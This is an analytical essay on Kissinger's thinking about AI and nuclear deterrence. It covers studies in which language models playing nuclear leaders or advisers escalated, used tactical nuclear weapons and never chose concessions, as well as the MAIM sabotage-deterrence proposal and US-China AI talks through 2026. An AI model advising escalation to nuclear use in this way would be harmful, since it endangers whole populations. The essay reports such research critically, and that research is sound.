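If both countries had had software that raised their readiness within seconds of detecting a rise on the other side, the letter would have arrived at the same speed and the officials would still have met. But once they ordered the alert, Soviet forces would have gone up a level, then American forces again, and both might have been at their highest readiness before Nixon's reply left the White House. Brezhnev would not have had the hours after midnight in which he could back down without having to say so.

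The example also counts against Kissinger, because the humans may have spent those hours acting on a mistake. He and Haig agreed at 10:20 that Moscow was exploiting the Watergate scandal, and Kissinger said the Soviets saw "a cripple facing impeachment". Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*, a summary of later research, reports new evidence that Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management". More time let both governments survive what was probably a misreading of Moscow, but it didn't lead the Americans to correct it.

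### Better information, or faster mistakes

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 excerpt from *Genesis* in Foreign Affairs, is more hopeful than the 2021 book that AI might help when people misread each other. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie describe AI as "immune to fear and favor" and say it could bring a new objectivity to strategic decisions, although they want to preserve human subjectivity in the use of force. They expect countries to keep some stability while humans remain the main actors, even with AI advisers. They warn that if AI became a practically independent political and military actor, the balance of power would give way to an "uncharted disequilibrium".

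The 1973 war suggests both the appeal and the limits of an objective adviser. On the morning it began, Schlesinger suspected that Israel had started it. According to the U.S. Defense Department's official history, he and his colleagues could see no strategic reason for Egypt and Syria to attack a stronger opponent. An adviser that took Sadat's aims seriously would have helped, but software that sorted intelligence faster might not have, because the officials had misjudged those aims.

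Whether current models are immune to fear and favor is something researchers can test, and two studies from 2026 did so in different ways.

Payne, of King's College London, had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choice in advance. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

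At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included mere signaling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. It also ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser choice to the top of the scale.

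Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of those choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9 percent.

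The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If a player had an independent 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, about 45 percent of games would still include nuclear use. Payne's design probably explains much of the remaining difference. His players faced an opponent who was also escalating, in a contest that one side had to win, and the states were fictional. He also cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios in which they appeared.

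Both studies cast doubt on the objectivity hoped for in *Genesis*, though neither shows what a government would do with an AI adviser, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect a reasonable view of the country or a prejudice. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and such inconsistency would give a general good reason to call the adviser "less predictable" than a bomb.

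### Whether the submarines stay hidden

How long leaders have to decide depends on whether their missiles can survive an attack, as well as on how fast the attack is. A president whose missiles are all in vulnerable silos may have to launch them before enemy warheads arrive. If enough of the missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, the president can wait for more information, whatever software the enemy uses. The case that AI weakens nuclear deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether AI can find the submarines.

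*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which AI lets a navy track enemy missile submarines. To prevent the submarines from retaliating, an attacker would have to sink every one. Suppose ten are at sea and AI gives the attacker a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so at least one would survive roughly two times in three. A single American missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of targets.

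This calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which may be wrong, because one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once. Even so, the attacker would have to risk its cities on a method it could never fully rehearse, against a navy that also had AI to help it hide. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat "hiding versus finding" as one of the four basic competitions that AI could reshape in war, which seems a better approach than assuming that the finder wins.

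A government that fears for its submarines may still prepare its other missiles to launch more quickly. This would create the shortage of time that Kissinger worried about, even if the submarines were safe all along.

### Deterrence by sabotage

After Kissinger's death, Schmidt argued that AI could have its own form of deterrence. With Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no evidence that Kissinger held this view, but it takes his analogy further than he did.

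The argument is that the first state to control a superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would watch for any project getting close and sabotage it, first by covert means or cyberattack and if necessary by striking the data centers. Because every state can foresee this, none would make an open bid for dominance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat this arrangement as a form of arms control, which makes sense if tacit limits count.

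MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently. Under MAD a government retaliates after an attack that it can hardly miss, while under MAIM it has to attack first, based on an estimate of what a rival's laboratory is about to achieve. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such estimates are unreliable because chips and data centers are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it surprised American officials with a strong model built cheaply. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage the project needlessly, or miss a new algorithm and fail to act when it mattered. If each side also expects the other to strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first, which makes crises unstable. The uncertainty about the Horinger data center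 suggests that the observability problem is serious.

Other critics doubt that the threats would produce a stable balance. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as more promising but points out that laboratories will improve their defenses. If the laboratories become very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack remains, and a government would have to risk a war to stop a computer program. The article also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than halt it.

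AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, argues that states still have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a rival with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. This argument depends heavily on whether nuclear-armed submarines would survive. If they would, the second state to reach superintelligence could still deter the first, and bombing a data center to prevent a temporary lead would risk far more than it gained.

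Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at the research organization RAND, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a country make its AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack, much as second-strike forces did in the Cold War. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurance. Both approaches depend on persuading each government that coming second in the AI race would not be fatal, and many people in Washington and Beijing may not believe it.

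## His arms-control proposals and whether the nuclear comparison is a good guide

Kissinger trusted talks more than threats, but for several years he said little about what the talks should achieve. In *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye praised *The Age of AI* but wished it had covered more about how to control AI at home and abroad. Nye could not yet see what arms control for AI would look like, since swarms of AI-guided drones are harder to verify than missiles, and the algorithms that guide them are harder still. He thought governments might limit the use of AI in military targeting, but probably not the development of AI in general.

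### What Kissinger and Allison asked for

*The Path to AI Arms Control* partly answered Nye in October 2023. Kissinger and Allison wanted President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to talk privately about AI, perhaps right after a summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese AI scientists would then advise both leaders before they met again. Kissinger and Allison modeled the group on "Track II" diplomacy, in which people with good judgment but no official standing talk more freely than diplomats can.

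They wanted a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. *The Age of AI* had also ended with a call for a commission, but according to Nye, that one was meant to keep the country competitive and make people aware of AI's effects. The commission proposed in 2023 would recommend mandatory safeguards, including a rule that companies stress-test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Later, countries with advanced AI programs would begin formal negotiations aimed at creating an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

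The list is modest for an article with "arms control" in its title, because it names no weapon or capability that either country should give up. That fits Kissinger's belief that people have to work out the concepts before diplomats can negotiate, but it left the hardest question to the advisory group.

### The Baruch plan and the agency

Other people asked for much more in 2023. Elon Musk wanted a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison rejected all three ideas because each would require the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty, and similar proposals had failed in the nuclear age.

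Their main example was the Baruch plan. At the end of the Second World War, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, suggested sharing control of the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain. A committee under Dean Acheson turned this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would hold all atomic weapons, while every country gave up the right to make its own. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the UN to negotiate it. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

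Much of the dispute was over the order of the steps. Under Baruch's version, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Stalin would have had to open Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. He wanted the American bombs destroyed first.

Kissinger and Allison concluded that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Kissinger's own career includes a partial exception. In November 1969, when he was national security adviser, Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. An international convention banned them in 1972, but it provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. Nixon could renounce them because he still had nuclear weapons, so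 the exception only slightly weakens Kissinger and Allison's conclusion.

The agency that Kissinger and Allison proposed would avoid this objection if it worked like the IAEA, but it would then ask very little of Washington and Beijing, the two governments they most wanted to restrain. The IAEA would not have alarmed Stalin much. It owns no weapons, and its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. The five recognized nuclear powers show inspectors only the civilian sites they choose to offer. If inspectors could enter any American or Chinese laboratory, the AI agency would face the same objection that defeated the Baruch Plan.

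An agency with weak powers could still help the two leaders keep dangerous models away from everyone else, which is roughly what the IAEA does for the nuclear powers. But it would need something to measure, and chips are a much less reliable sign of danger than uranium.

### What the two governments did

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) called this result "nebulous". Officials from both countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

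On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had asked for something close to this in 2021. The promise was easy to make, since neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check that the promise was kept.

The next step came a year and a half later, in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. He and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not answer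 at once and that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Xi accepted the idea later that week, during his state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

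Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" begins without a human. In Kissinger's example, a commander sends an AI weapon to hit target A, but the weapon chooses something else. This would break the first version of the agreement, but the second would allow it because a human had started the operation.

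The alert channel is vague too. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would come close to something Kissinger and Allison wanted. But in the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

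As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge, but not to any limit that either could verify. An agency like the IAEA looks further off. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Talks on autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention in Geneva began in 2014 and have not produced a binding treaty.

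The US government has requested, but not required, testing before release. An order that Trump signed on June 2 asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, according to the historian Niall Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). In March, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI.

### A technology with no bomb-grade form

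Diplomats may have achieved so little because the nuclear comparison leads them to seek the wrong kind of agreement. Kissinger and Allison partly anticipated this criticism when they wrote that the differences between the technologies mattered at least as much as the similarities. Allison went a little further in 2024, calling the differences "more salient" in *The National Insecurity of AI*. Given these concessions, it is unfair to accuse either man of treating AI as a new kind of bomb, and anyone who uses the comparison has to explain why each lesson they draw from nuclear history applies to AI.

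Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks a very important feature of nuclear technology, a clear line between civilian and military use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with less than 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90. A country can therefore run power stations and promise to keep its enrichment far below bomb-grade, and US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aim to prevent the spread of weapons. AI has no such threshold. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

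The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. Governments have quarreled over Iran's centrifuges for more than twenty years for that reason. But inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and 90 percent is widely recognized as weapons-grade, while there is no comparable measurement for a language model.

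Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what governments do with AI than what they build. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed at the Moscow summit of May 1972, which also produced SALT I. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement left both countries free to build any ship, but it required captains to keep clear of each other, not to simulate attacks, and to give notice of dangerous maneuvers. New kinds of ship did not make it obsolete. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the duty to give notice to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The channel agreed in September 2026 is meant for incidents, and neither government has offered to announce its training runs.

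This is probably a better model for the current talks than SALT, but it relied on captains knowing what had happened in a near-collision and who was responsible. With AI this is often unclear, and the victim of an AI-run cyberattack may know neither. Klyman and Piliero also cite Barack Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

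The Outer Space Treaty could be a model for handling another problem, the power of private companies. It holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong reason to police their countries' laboratories. Kissinger and Allison only wanted Biden and Xi to discuss the problem.

Dumbacher (2025) makes a broader criticism in *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She calls artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, a "non-kinetic" technology like the internet, radio and automation. Such technologies have military effects only through something else, such as a pipeline or a fighter jet. Governments have written binding treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but mostly nonbinding recommendations on cyberwarfare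 and nothing on automation. Dumbacher thinks leaders feel less urgency when harms are intangible, and she sees no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

Her prediction has held up so far, but radio is a more encouraging precedent than she allows. International rules on radio frequencies are binding, and countries mostly follow them because interference would disrupt their own broadcasts. It is hard to think of an AI rule that countries would have such a strong reason of their own to follow. She also lists autonomous weapons among the kinetic technologies, on which governments have done more. The promises of 2024 and 2026 fit that pattern, since they concern AI in military decisions and don't limit the models themselves.

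### No Hiroshima, and perhaps a lot of luck

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Governments may refuse real limits on AI until something similar happens.

The history is a little more hopeful than that. The Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, did more for arms control than the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After the bombings, the Baruch plan failed and the American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously. In 1963, the year after the crisis, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. AI could produce a near miss too, although governments would have to recognize it as one and tell each other about it. This is the best argument for the alert channel, although the proposal is still vague.

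Near misses also raise doubts about how well Kissinger's experience can guide AI policy. Allison attributes the long peace between great powers to "grace and good fortune" as well as wise statecraft, and recalls that Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba between one in three and even. If the risk of nuclear war had been a hypothetical 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 78 years without one would have been 0.99 to the 78th power, or about 46 percent. The peaceful record is therefore only weak evidence that Cold War methods were safe, and a government that copied them for AI might be relying on luck.

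Allison doubts that the peace will last another generation, but he thinks the period produced things worth copying. One was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. Once the Americans had such locks, they wanted the Soviets to have them too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find the equivalent for AI.

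The testing methods that Bessent hopes to exchange may be the closest equivalent to locks on nuclear weapons, but they are harder to share safely because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Engineers could train a model on a good test of whether it can break into a power grid, which could make it better at doing so. Kissinger had warned that describing a danger can teach an adversary to create it.

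### Broken treaties and the race

McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, begins by noting that people have turned to nuclear arms control for ideas about AI just as it is collapsing. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban. New START expired in February 2026. Kissinger's ABM Treaty had already ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew.

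A treaty that lasted thirty years did not fail just because it ended, and McNamara notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived. But the collapses suggest that agreements between two rivals depend on their relationship. An AI agreement between the United States and China might not survive a serious crisis over Taiwan, when both countries would need it most.

McNamara also argues that this way of talking intensifies the race and could lead to less safe AI. Leaders who think of AI as an arms race reason that a country that falls behind will lose its standing as a great power. He mentions Vladimir Putin, who has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear program. But McNamara does not want to drop the comparison, because he thinks it also works as a warning.

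It is hard to know how much damage the comparison does, since the United States and China would have plenty of commercial and military reasons to compete without it. Its effect depends largely on whether people think of 1945 and see a monopoly to be won, or think of 1972 and see a stalemate to be managed. Kissinger's best-known sentence was about the advent of nuclear weapons, but he drew most of his advice from the later stalemate.

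### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, thinks the world is closer to 1945. He points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and other critical infrastructure. He estimates that the United States would have such models at least six months before China, and compares this lead to the four years when only the United States had the bomb. He worries that fear might lead China to, for example, take control of the waters around Taiwan, and with them the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

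Ferguson's remedy is détente, the easing of tension that Kissinger pursued with Moscow in the 1970s, this time based on AI arms control. The Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China should negotiate now because being behind leaves it exposed to an American attack. He wants the United States and China to use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

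Kissinger's own analogy weakens his proposal. In 1946 the Soviet Union had good reason to fear the United States, which was ahead, and it refused a deal and built a bomb. China could reason the same way and catch up before agreeing to keep others from getting advanced AI. An agreement would also require China to stop its companies from publishing their best open-weight models, one of the few areas of AI where it leads.

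Events since June have supported Ferguson's argument more than one might expect. Xi agreed to the alert channel and called for coordination on safety while China was still behind. The reluctance has come from the United States, which is ahead. Trump said in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Ferguson argues that Washington cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race because it has spent more on interest payments than on defense since 2024. But Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.
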